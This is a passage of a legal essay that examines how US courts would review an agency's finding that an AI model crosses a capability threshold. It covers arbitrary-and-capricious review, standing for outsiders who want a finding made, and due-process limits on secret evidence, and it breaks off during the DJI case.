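The Supreme Court gave the test its usual form in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1981 its safety agency cancelled the requirement because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that owners could easily detach. The Court unanimously found the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had not discussed requiring airbags, which would have avoided the problem of detachable belts.

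The Court listed four faults that make a decision arbitrary. One is relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. If an AI statute concerned only what a model can do, a finding based on the developer's politics would fail for this reason. Another is entirely overlooking an important aspect of the problem, as the safety agency did with airbags. In the running example, that aspect might be whether the testers' prompts amounted to human assistance.

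A court will also set aside a decision if the agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence. The agency could not write that the model worked alone if its own logs recorded testers correcting the code. The last ground, which is hard to prove, is that the decision is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could account for it. Three solved coding puzzles would not support a finding about week-long research tasks, but a developer would struggle to argue that 112 successes in 200 runs were also too little evidence.

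The test leaves judges some freedom in how closely they examine an agency's decision. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues for deferential review, in which courts uphold a decision if it is reasonable and the agency has reasonably explained it. He traces this view to cases from before the APA. In a 1936 case, Justice Cardozo refused to strike down federal accounting rules merely because they might be unwise; challengers had to show that the rules were closer to a whim. But Cardozo still worked through the company's objections one by one, so even this older form of deference involved reading the agency's reasons.

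### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Government lawyers defending a capability finding would probably cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) early in their argument. The Supreme Court decided the case eighteen days before *State Farm*, and it came out of the same nuclear dispute as *Vermont Yankee*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried waste would never leak. It admitted that this was uncertain, because water might enter the salt beds where it expected to store the waste. The D.C. Circuit struck down the assumption, and the Supreme Court reversed, 8 to 0.

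Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing this kind of determination, as opposed to a simple finding of fact, must generally be "at its most deferential".

The passage was only one of three reasons for the result. The other two were that the assumption served a limited purpose and that it was a single figure in a table that the Commission had deliberately made pessimistic elsewhere. No party seriously disputed that a leak-proof site was the more likely outcome; they disagreed about whether the licensing boards should be allowed to weigh the uncertainty themselves. A finding that halts a training run has no such limited purpose, and the developer would dispute the prediction itself. *Baltimore Gas* therefore supports an AI agency less strongly than its best-known sentence suggests.

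The distinction between predictions and simple facts also matters. The number of times a model succeeded in a test is a fact, while an estimate of what it could do with better tools or in the hands of a skilled criminal is a prediction. An agency would have an incentive to present its finding as a prediction, but it would then have to show that the statute calls for one and that predicting AI capabilities is within its expertise. A new office with a handful of testers might find it difficult to show that expertise.

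### How much evidence is enough

Where a statute requires a hearing on the record, the agency must support its findings with substantial evidence, a standard that is less demanding than it sounds. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a former construction worker had applied for disability benefits, and the Social Security Administration had to decide whether he could still do other work. An expert witness testified that there were 240,000 jobs nationwide for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters. She said the figures came partly from her own surveys but declined to hand the surveys over because they were in confidential client files, and the hearing officer did not require her to.

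The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that an expert witness's refusal to share her data did not automatically prevent her testimony from counting as substantial evidence. Justice Kagan wrote that the threshold for substantial evidence is not high, though it requires more than a mere scintilla. A refusal might still make an expert less believable, and in some cases the testimony might then fall short. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought bare figures from a witness who withheld her data could not meet even this standard.

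An AI agency that kept its test questions secret would find *Biestek* useful. If an evaluator testified that the model had passed 56% of confidential runs, the developer could not have the testimony thrown out merely because it had not seen the questions. It could argue that this evaluator, on this record, had given no reason to believe the number. The developer should demand the data at the hearing, so that any refusal becomes part of the record. (Whether due process separately entitles it to the evidence is a different question.)

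Informal orders and most rules face arbitrary-and-capricious review instead. The judges in *Ethyl* treated that as the easier test for an agency to pass. In 1984, Judge Antonin Scalia wrote for the same court, in a case about data processing by banks, that the two tests did not really differ on whether the facts supported a decision. Under either test, a developer would have to show that no reasonable official could have relied on the agency's score. Showing that its own score of 42% was somewhat more credible would help little.

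### The agency's own reasons

The developer has a better chance if the agency explained itself badly. Under the first *Chenery* decision, of 1943, a court can uphold an agency's finding only for the reasons the agency itself gave. Bolinder notes that it matters both who gives the reason and when. In the running example, if the agency relied only on its 200 runs and a contractor later got a success rate of 70%, government lawyers could not use the later test to defend the finding. The judge also could not uphold it on the theory that the model's skill was obvious from other evidence.

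The Court enforced this rule again in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023). An appeals court had found legal errors in an FDIC order banning a Michigan banker from the industry, but it upheld the order because it thought the evidence was sufficient. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument. It held that the FDIC had to reconsider the matter under the correct legal standard, because the choice of sanction belonged to the agency. But a developer that wins on this ground may gain only a few months if the agency reissues the same decision with new reasoning, as the SEC did after *Chenery*.

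### An unanswered comment

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how much a single gap in an agency's explanation can matter. The EPA had decided that 23 states were doing too little about pollution that drifts across their borders, and it proposed one federal plan for all of them. According to *Federal Administrative Law* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2025), commenters objected that the agency's cost analysis assumed every state would take part and would have to be redone if some dropped out. Courts then blocked the EPA's rejection of some of the states' own plans, which made it more likely that some states would drop out. The EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the federal plan in force for whichever states remained.

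Five justices held that the clause was not an explanation, and the Court stayed the rule. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the EPA had apparently drawn its limits from nationwide industry data, so the number of states might have made no difference. The dissenters may well have been right about the engineering, but the majority would not consider their argument because the EPA had not made it, and under *Chenery* a court cannot uphold a rule on grounds the agency did not give.

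An AI agency could make the same mistake. Suppose the developer comments that eight of the 40 tasks have faulty scoring and account for 36 of the model's 112 successes. Without those tasks, the model's success rate falls to 76 of 160 runs, or 47.5%, which is below the threshold. If the agency replied only that its finding would stand even without the disputed tasks, a court could treat the reply as no answer. The agency might have a good reason to keep all eight, but it would have to put that reason in writing before the case began. An informal order may not have a formal comment period, but ignoring such an objection could still amount to overlooking an important aspect of the problem under *State Farm*.

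### The e-cigarette and railway cases

The Court was more forgiving a year later in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), which concerned the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to let two companies sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids. The law required companies to show that a new product was appropriate for the protection of public health. According to the facts reproduced by Hickman and colleagues, the FDA had told applicants that it would not require long-term studies. It then received applications for more than 6.5 million products from over 500 companies. In an internal memo in July 2021, the agency said an application had a "fatal flaw" if it included neither a randomised trial nor a study following users over time. It relaxed this position in a second memo in August, then withdrew that memo eight days later.

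The companies argued that the FDA had changed the rules after they applied. An agency that changes position must normally show that it knows it is doing so, give good reasons and consider whether people relied on the old policy. The Court unanimously held that the FDA's decisions were consistent enough with its earlier guidance on scientific evidence, even though Justice Alito described the agency as "feeling its way toward a final stance". The FDA had also stressed the importance of plans to keep the products away from children but then, to save time, had not evaluated them. The Court sent that issue back to the lower court to reconsider whether the error was harmless.

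This is encouraging for an agency that must judge AI models while the methods are still developing. It may leave its evidence requirements somewhat open and become stricter as it learns. But it would risk a lawsuit if it told developers that certain evidence would be critical, such as their own red-team reports (records of attempts to break or misuse a model), and then did not read it.

The Supreme Court went further towards deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil from a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board for saying too little about the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Writing for the majority, Justice Kavanaugh told judges not to micromanage an agency's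 choices about how far to take its analysis, and repeated the instruction from *Baltimore Gas* on scientific and predictive judgments.

An AI agency would cite this opinion to defend a decision to stop at 40 tasks. The developer would answer that the statute in the railway case only requires agencies to study environmental effects, whereas a capability threshold dictates what the agency decides. I would not read *Ohio* as requiring perfect analysis, though. The EPA lost that case because it had not addressed the relevant issue, whereas the railway board had written at length and its critics wanted more. An agency can probably choose a rough method if it explains the choice and answers the main objections.

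### Must an agency earn deference?

These cases reflect a disagreement about why judges defer to agencies. One view is that judges owe agencies deference because Congress gave them the decision and they know more than judges do. The other is that an agency must earn deference by showing its reasoning.

Elliott (2021), a former law clerk to Bazelon, takes the second view in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*. He objects that some lower courts cite *Baltimore Gas* and then uphold whatever the agency did without addressing the challenger's arguments. He argues that this treats people as experts merely because they work for the government, even where the agency's own scientists disagreed with the decision, and encourages officials to present policy choices as science. He wants judges to look harder at decisions at the frontiers of science, because policy plays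 a larger part where the science is unclear and because a documented basis lets the agency reconsider when the science changes.

That last point is especially strong for AI, where a test can be out of date within months. But if judges scrutinize findings most closely where the least is known, agencies may wait for better evidence, and the harm a statute was meant to prevent may happen first. Wright gave much the same reason for upholding the lead rule. Bazelon's fear was that judges can also make scientific errors that are difficult to correct. Bolinder adds the democratic argument that a court substituting its judgment for the agency's takes over a choice Congress gave to the agency.

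"Expertise" has several meanings. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* observes that judges sometimes use the word for an agency's greater competence in scientific matters, but often blend this meaning with other ideas. The National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025) records an example from Howard Shelanski, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations. He said that how often a given concentration of coal dust causes lung disease is a scientific question, while what level counts as "dangerous" is a policy question. Likewise, an AI agency's skill at running tests would not make it an expert on how much capability society should tolerate.

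Speakers at the same National Academies workshop expected courts to keep deferring to agencies on science after *Loper Bright*, which ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes. They also described agencies losing experienced staff. If the people who understood the tests have left, the agency's expertise is a weaker reason to defer, although Congress's decision to give the agency the job still provides some reason.

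The two views would lead to different results when the finding is short. Suppose an agency writes only that "our evaluators, applying their professional judgment, conclude that the model meets the threshold". A judge who thinks an agency is owed deference because of its position might let that stand if the scores were in the record. Elliott would send it back to the agency, and I think *State Farm* and *Ohio* support him, because neither the developer nor the judge could tell from that sentence how the evaluators got from the scores to the conclusion.

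## Who can sue when the government declines to make a finding, 1985 to 2026

An agency may also investigate a model and decline to make a finding. Suppose the agency in the running example decides that the developer's 84 successes are a better measure than its own 112, ends its investigation, and lets the next training run go ahead. Outside researchers who repeated the agency's test and also got 56% think this is a serious mistake and want a judge to make the agency reconsider. They will find it much harder to get into court than the developer would have if the agency had made a finding.

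In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that people whom a regulation directly commands can almost always show standing. Standing is usually much harder to show for someone who complains that the government regulates a third party too little. That person must also identify a decision, or a failure to decide, that courts can review.

### Decisions not to act

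In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that the prisoners could not challenge the refusal. Courts presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce, because the agency has to weigh its staffing, its chances of success and the other violations it could pursue. They can review the decision if Congress has set guidelines for the agency to follow. The Court did not decide whether they can also do so when an agency wrongly believes it lacks jurisdiction, or adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its responsibilities.

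An agency that closed its file on a model without making a finding would rely on *Heckler*, especially if it wrote that it had ten evaluators and more urgent models to test. The researchers would answer that they want a finding of fact, which comes before any enforcement. They would have a decent argument if the statute says that the agency "shall determine" whether a model meets the threshold, because that wording gives a judge a standard to apply.

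The APA treats a failure to act as agency action and lets judges compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), or *SUWA*, limits that power. An environmental group complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress had told it to keep suitable for wilderness. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a plaintiff must identify a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, and the duty to protect the land left the Bureau to choose the means. The Congressional Research Service notes that a plaintiff also cannot sue for the wholesale improvement of a programme.

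A suit demanding that an agency "monitor frontier AI properly" would fail for this reason. A determination about one named model is discrete enough, but the statute in the running example does not specify which models the agency must examine or set a deadline. The government would therefore argue that both choices belong to the agency. Even if the researchers won, under *SUWA* the judge could order the agency to make a determination but could not dictate the result.

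Where no deadline exists, the researchers could sue over unreasonable delay. The D.C. Circuit set out the usual test in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). Judges ask whether Congress indicated a timetable, whether health is at stake, and how an order would affect the agency's other work. They tolerate long delays. In 2017 another federal appeals court ordered the EPA to propose a new standard for lead paint hazards within 90 days, eight years after the agency had granted a petition for one. Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* describes a pending case in which two environmental groups say the EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards for all types of incinerators. Even an order that came after only two years would be of little use if the developer had already replaced the model.

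### The need for a personal injury

Standing is a separate obstacle. Congress cannot remove it because it comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The leading case is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before they fund projects that might harm endangered species, and a 1986 rule exempted projects abroad. Two members of the environmental group challenging the rule had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see threatened animals, and said they hoped to go back. The Supreme Court held that this hope did not give the group standing, because the two members had no actual plans to return. An injury must be concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either present or imminent.

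The Supreme Court applied the test to a safety decision in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Doctors who opposed abortion sued the FDA for relaxing the conditions on mifepristone, an abortion drug. They argued that more women would suffer complications and need the doctors' time in emergency rooms. The Court unanimously held that the doctors lacked standing. It distinguished speculative links, where nobody can predict how third parties will behave, from attenuated ones, where the harm is predictable but too far removed from the government's decision. Kavanaugh wrote that an emergency doctor could not challenge a higher speed limit because more crash victims might arrive.

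By the same reasoning, a network security engineer probably could not sue on the ground that a more capable model would mean more break-ins to clean up. In the running example, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer will complete its larger run, that the new model will be dangerous, that someone will misuse it or lose control of it, and that the harm will reach the plaintiff. Most of those steps depend on people who are not parties to the lawsuit. The doctors had also argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. The Court has long rejected this "if not us, who?" argument, as explained in the Federalist Society's summary of the case.

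### *Massachusetts v. EPA*

Outsiders have nevertheless forced an agency to reconsider its refusal to make a threshold finding. In 1999 a group of private organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to do so if it judged that the emissions contributed to air pollution that might reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. The EPA refused in 2003, and Massachusetts and others sued. The agency had said that it had no authority over these gases and would not regulate them even if it did.

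In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court found that the state had standing. According to affidavits the EPA had not contested, global sea levels had risen 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century, and the state owned much of the coast the water was starting to cover. The EPA argued that rising emissions from China and India would cancel out any cut from American cars. The majority replied that a cut would slow the global increase whatever happened elsewhere, and that the risk of catastrophe, "though remote, is nevertheless real". It also quoted a D.C. Circuit decision under which the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability a plaintiff needs to show.

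Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, disputed the evidence. One expert predicted that sea level would rise by 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the computer model used to map the land that would be lost had an average error of about 30 centimetres. He thought an injury forecast a century ahead from several uncertain estimates could not count as imminent.

On the merits, the Supreme Court held that the agency's reasons for refusing had to come from the statute. The EPA had cited voluntary programmes, the President's negotiations with developing countries and the inefficiency of acting piecemeal, but none of these reasons concerned whether the gases contributed to climate change. The agency could decline to act only if it found that the gases did not contribute, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide. Uncertainty justified a refusal to decide only if it was so profound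 that the agency could not make a reasoned judgment. The majority did not order the EPA to make the finding, and stressed that courts review such refusals very deferentially.

An AI agency might decline to make a finding because developers already test their models voluntarily, or because a finding would help Chinese competitors. Under *Massachusetts*, those reasons would be vulnerable if the statute bases the finding only on what a model can do. A lower threshold makes refusal harder to defend. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rebuffs Challenge To EPA's PFOA And PFOS Hazardous Substance Rule* reports that in August 2026 the court upheld the designation of two industrial chemicals under a law covering substances that "may present substantial danger". Industry groups had argued that a possibility of harm was not enough, and the court held that the EPA did not have to show that harm will occur. If an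 AI statute used the phrase "may present substantial danger", its agency could hardly refuse a finding just because the danger was unproven.

The precedent may not help someone who wants a finding about one AI model. The Court distinguished *Heckler* because the EPA had denied a petition for a rule. Such denials are less frequent than decisions not to enforce, more often involve legal questions, and require a public explanation. A finding about one model is more like an order, and the APA gives people a general right to petition only for rules. The researchers would therefore do better to request a rule requiring the agency to test every model above a certain size and publish the results. If the agency refused, they could challenge its reasons in court, provided at least one of them had standing.

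### The finding and its repeal

The EPA made the endangerment finding in December 2009, and three administrations relied on it to regulate vehicle emissions. On 12 February 2026 the agency finalised a rule repealing both the finding and all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The EPA's proposal had also argued that the science was too uncertain, but its final rule relied on limits to its authority, the small share of emissions that comes from new American vehicles, and the futility of regulating them, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's timeline.

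The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) judges these arguments weak, although its author once wrote a brief supporting the EPA's reading of the act. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), and *Loper Bright* left earlier decisions about particular statutes in place. The Court could still overrule that decision, but it rarely reverses its own interpretation of a statute.

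Health and environmental groups sued on the day the rule was published, and 24 states followed in March. Several environmental petitioners asked the D.C. Circuit to put off briefing proposals for 90 days so that the EPA could reconsider (E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). In April the court postponed the schedule until it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), a commentary hostile to the finding. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), also a partisan source, reported that there was still no schedule for the main briefs in mid-August. Eighteen young people asked the court to suspend the repeal in the meantime, but a panel refused on 5 October (Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026). The refusal left open whether they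 have standing and whether the repeal is lawful.

A repeal is easier to challenge than a failure to act, because the agency has taken a final action and given reasons for it. If an AI agency withdrew a positive finding, outsiders would not have to overcome *SUWA*, and *Heckler* would be a weaker objection, but they would still need a plaintiff with an injury.

### Five possible plaintiffs

A state would probably be the best outsider to bring the case in the running example. The majority in *Massachusetts* gave the state "special solicitude" because it was protecting its territory and Congress had given it a right to challenge the refusal. A state also runs hospitals, water systems and computer networks that a dangerous model could damage. But a model's skill at research engineering doesn't directly cause such damage, and the state would have no injury as tangible as Massachusetts's shrinking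 coastline unless someone had already used the model to attack its systems. *United States v. Texas* (2023) is another obstacle. Two states said that federal immigration policy led to too few arrests and cost them money, and the Supreme Court held 8 to 1 that they lacked standing to demand more arrests.

A rival developer might have a simpler claim. It might, for example, have to wait for approval because the agency made a positive finding about its model, while a competitor without such a finding trains freely. Lost sales are a concrete injury, and *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* lists competitors among those whom lax regulation of another business may harm. A trade association for electric transport is among the petitioners in the greenhouse-gas litigation.

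A rival suing under the APA must show that its interest arguably falls within the "zone of interests" of the law it invokes. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit rejected a suit by companies that sold advanced waste treatment and wanted stricter disposal rules, because Congress had passed the law to protect health, not to enlarge their market. The Supreme Court has since described the test as undemanding, so a rival might pass it by arguing that a safety law should bind all developers equally. It would still have to overcome *Heckler*, and a judge might suspect that it mainly wanted to slow a competitor down.

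An employee of the developer may know more than anyone else about what the model can do, but neither that knowledge nor distress at the employer's conduct counts as an injury. The employee would have a better claim if the finding carried a personal benefit. For instance, the statute might protect staff from dismissal for raising safety concerns, but only at developers whose models have crossed the threshold. An employee facing dismissal could then argue that the missing finding had deprived them of that protection. Otherwise the employee is more useful as a witness for another plaintiff. Massachusetts, for example, relied on an affidavit from a former head of the EPA's work on vehicle pollution, who predicted that other countries would adopt the technology developed to meet American standards.

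A safety organisation can sue over its own injury or a member's. It cannot create an injury by spending money on research and advocacy against the decision; Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* quotes the rule that an organisation may not "spend its way into standing". If it sues for a member, it must show that the member was injured, and Justice Thomas doubts that organisations should be able to sue for their members at all.

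Its best route to standing is probably to claim that it was denied information. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the commission to find that a pro-Israel lobbying group was a "political committee", a status that would have required the group to disclose its donors and spending, but the commission declined. The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that the voters had standing because they could not get information that, on their reading, the law required the group to publish. They had standing even though millions of other voters lacked the same information and the commission might reach the same result again for a different reason. *Heckler* did not bar the suit, because the statute expressly let people challenge the dismissal of a complaint.

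*Akins* is the closest precedent for an outsider who wants a capability finding, because the voters in that case also wanted an agency to place a named organisation above a legal threshold. If a positive finding obliged the developer to publish its test results, an organisation that needed them for its work could make a similar claim. In the running example, the finding leads only to a pause and an approval, so *Akins* would not help. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court indicated that a plaintiff must suffer some harmful consequence from not receiving the information.

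Outsiders can also sue to enforce a right to information about how an agency reached its view. In August 2025 two environmental groups sued over a panel of five scientists whom the Energy Department had engaged to criticise mainstream climate science. The EPA's repeal proposal relied on the panel's report. A federal judge held that the panel had violated the rules on open meetings and balanced membership for advisory committees, and the department had to release the panel's records. An AI agency that relied on a private panel of evaluators could face a similar suit.

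Under *Akins*, an ordinary member of the public who fears a catastrophe does not lose standing merely because everyone else faces the same danger, but the danger must still be concrete and imminent. Courts have occasionally accepted small risks as grounds for standing when someone could measure them. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. One expert had put the added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000, so the group could expect two to four cases among its nearly 500,000 members.

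The next year, the same court became stricter, requiring both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is counted. The Supreme Court then held in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) that a group must identify a member who faces harm and cannot rely on the likelihood that some member does. A group suing over a threat to everyone could partly avoid this problem, since it could name any member. But there is no agreed estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe comparable to the cancer estimate, let alone of how much one missing finding adds to that risk. The remark in *Massachusetts* about drastic injuries helps this plaintiff in principle, but after *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* a federal judge would very probably dismiss the case.

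### What Congress could change

Congress could remove several of these obstacles by careful drafting. Suppose the statute said that "within 120 days of a developer's notice, the agency shall determine whether the model meets the threshold, and shall publish its reasons and the test results". The determination would be discrete and mandatory, as *SUWA* requires. A missed deadline would be much easier to prove than unreasonable delay, and *Heckler* would have little force. The duty to publish would also support an informational claim under *Akins*.

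More people could sue if the statute had a citizen-suit clause, which lets private people sue to enforce it. The Clean Air Act's clause lets any person sue the EPA for failing to perform a duty that leaves it no discretion. In *Bennett v. Spear*, the Supreme Court held that similar words in the Endangered Species Act lifted the zone-of-interests limit, so ranchers with a commercial motive could sue. Such a clause would also lift that limit for a rival developer.

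No citizen-suit clause could give standing to a person without an injury. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue, but the environmental group in *Lujan* still lost. The Court held that Congress cannot turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a private right that anyone may enforce. Justice Kennedy wrote separately that Congress may define new injuries and chains of causation if it identifies the injury and connects it to the people entitled to sue. In *Massachusetts* the Court adopted his view and added that a plaintiff with a procedural right need not show that the correct procedure would have changed the result. A clause for "operators of hospitals and power networks that a covered model could disrupt" would therefore be safer than one for "any person", though each operator would still have to show a real threat to it.

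Article III does not bind state courts. A state legislature could let any resident ask a state judge to order a state agency to test a model. (The European Union has its own action against institutions that fail to act.)

### Should outsiders be able to sue?

The main argument for letting more people sue is that the present rules give an agency a reason to avoid positive findings. A developer with expensive lawyers will almost certainly challenge a positive finding, but a mistaken decision not to make one may never reach a judge. This would matter less if victims could sue afterward, but money is a poor remedy for a catastrophe. The majority in *Massachusetts* quoted an older warning that if courts turn people away because many others share their injury, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody".

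The opposing argument is that if anyone could demand a determination, an agency with limited staff might test models in the order people sued over them rather than in order of danger. Developers could also use the right against each other. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Massachusetts*, objected that nothing in the Clean Air Act limited the reasons for deferring a judgment to scientific uncertainty. An AI agency might reasonably want to wait for a better test. If a judge forced it to answer early, it could issue a hasty negative finding, which the developer would then use to reassure customers and regulators. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in the mifepristone case that people who want stricter rules can take their concerns to Congress and the executive branch.

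That last answer is weaker when Congress has already passed the rule and the complaint is that the agency will not apply it. The concern about staffing is more serious, but it is mainly a reason not to let outsiders choose which models the agency examines. It is a much weaker objection to requiring the agency to decide on every model above a published size and to give written reasons that a state or another injured party could challenge. The agency could still find that a model does not meet the standard, and a judge would review that finding with the usual deference.

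## Secret evidence and the right to notice, 2001 to 2026

An agency that makes a positive finding may refuse to show the developer the evidence, for example because the testers used intelligence reports or because the test tasks explain how to attack a power grid. The APA helps the developer little, because it requires hardly any procedure for an informal order. The developer's main argument comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone, including a company, of liberty or property without due process of law. The D.C. Circuit's rulings on due process and secret evidence come from cases about alleged terrorists and Chinese companies, so applying them to AI again requires an argument from analogy.

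### The terrorist-list cases

A 1996 statute lets the Secretary of State designate foreign terrorist organisations. Banks must then block a designated group's funds, its members cannot enter the United States, and anyone who knowingly supports it commits a crime. As Sentelle (2001) described the process in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, the Secretary compiled a record without telling the group, could include press stories and hearsay, and could rely on classified material that the group would never see. If the group sued, the government could submit that material to the judges ex parte (without the other side) and in camera (in private).

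The case concerned two Iranian opposition groups, the National Council of Resistance and the People's Mojahedin, which the State Department considered one organisation under two names. The judges read the classified file and upheld the designation under the statute. But they held that the procedure violated due process, because the groups claimed an American bank account that the government had blocked without hearing them.

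The groups first had to show that they had constitutional rights. In 1999 the same court had held that a foreign entity with no property or presence in the United States has none. By 2001 the council had an office in Washington, and because the government insisted that the council and the Mojahedin were one group, the court treated both as present. A foreign AI developer with no American staff or assets might fail at this step, even if many Americans had downloaded its model.

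The government argued that national security justified hearing the groups only after designating them. The D.C. Circuit (2001) treated what process was due and when it was due as separate questions. Because of secrecy, the Secretary did not have to disclose classified evidence, but secrecy did not justify making the groups wait. The judges drafted a two-sentence sample letter telling a group that the Secretary was considering designating it, would use classified information and an attached summary of the other evidence, and would accept evidence in reply. They could not see how such a letter would harm foreign policy.

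The Secretary therefore had to notify a group after tentatively deciding to designate it, give it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply at least in writing. The government could delay notice until after the designation only if it showed a "particularized need" to do so. The court left the designation in place while the Secretary followed these steps. The Secretary designated the Mojahedin again, and the D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld the new decision.

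The Mojahedin asked to come off the US terrorist list in 2008, saying they had renounced violence and handed their weapons to American forces in Iraq. The Secretary of State refused and only then gave them a heavily redacted 20-page summary of the evidence. The government declassified more evidence twice during the lawsuit that followed, including a claim that the group had trained women in Karbala for suicide attacks. The group first answered that claim in its final brief to the court, which does not decide whether such reports are true.

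In the D.C. Circuit's *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the government argued that the late disclosure was harmless because the key information behind the decision was classified. The court disagreed because a convincing reply to the unclassified evidence might have changed the Secretary's view of the classified evidence. The government also objected that the statute gave the Secretary only 180 days to decide, but the court would not let a deadline override the Constitution. The court told the Secretary to say which sources she believed and which part of the legal test each one supported, because some reports in the record included warnings that their sources' reliability was unknown.

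The court did not decide whether a decision that relies critically on undisclosed classified evidence can satisfy due process. In earlier terrorist-list cases, the unclassified evidence had been enough by itself. Judge Henderson, concurring, thought precedent had already answered the question in the government's favour. She would have upheld the refusal on the classified evidence alone if she had been sure the Secretary had relied on it. A capability finding based only on classified tests would force a court to decide the question.

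### Ralls and the President's decisions

*Ralls v. CFIUS* extended these rights to the buyer in a business deal. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's action.

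The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the bar on judicial review covered the President's decision but not the process leading up to it. The court could not review whether the wind farms threatened national security, but it found that Ralls had not had a fair chance to answer the case against it. It ordered that Ralls receive the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to respond, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). Until then, the government had typically shared nothing about its reasons, classified or not, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek*.

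If Congress left the last step of a capability finding to the President, the developer would lose APA review of that step under *Franklin*. Under *Ralls*, it would probably keep its right to receive notice and see the unclassified evidence, unless Congress very clearly barred constitutional claims too.

The government had also argued that Ralls had no property worth protecting, because it bought the companies knowing that the President might undo the deal. The court replied that Ralls owned them fully under state law once the purchase closed, and that the government cannot avoid due process by warning owners that it may take their property. An AI statute would give developers the same kind of warning. A developer with a trained model and signed contracts for computing power could cite *Ralls*, since valid contracts are property. Its claim would be weaker if the law had always required approval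 for large training runs, because an applicant does not yet have a right to permission. In the running example, the developer was free to train until the agency made its finding, so it would lose something it already had.

### TikTok and the filings the Court did not use

The Supreme Court avoided the question of secret evidence in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government filed classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. The Court unanimously upheld the law against a First Amendment challenge and said it had relied only on the public record. That record included substantial evidence that the app collected data on about 170 million American users and that Chinese law can compel companies to hand data over.

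Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered the secret filings. He thought secret evidence in court raises obvious constitutional concerns, because the government must usually disclose its evidence so that the other side can try to show it is untrue. No other justice joined his opinion, and the Court did not say that the government may never use secret evidence.

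A court reviewing a capability finding could not always avoid the secret evidence by relying on the public record, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*. That case concerned an act of Congress, which the Court could uphold if the public record justified it. When a court reviews an agency's decision, *Chenery* bars it from replacing the agency's secret reasons with adequate ones from the public file. A district court made that mistake in the case of the drone maker DJI.

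### DJI and a fully redacted reason

Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Companies on the list cannot contract with the Defense or Homeland Security departments and lose some Energy Department support. The phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction in 2021 against its listing on an earlier list. The Pentagon put DJI on the annual list in 2022, 2024 and 2025, each time without advance notice. The 2025 listing depended on two findings, which the D.C. Circuit reviewed in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), issued on 14 August.

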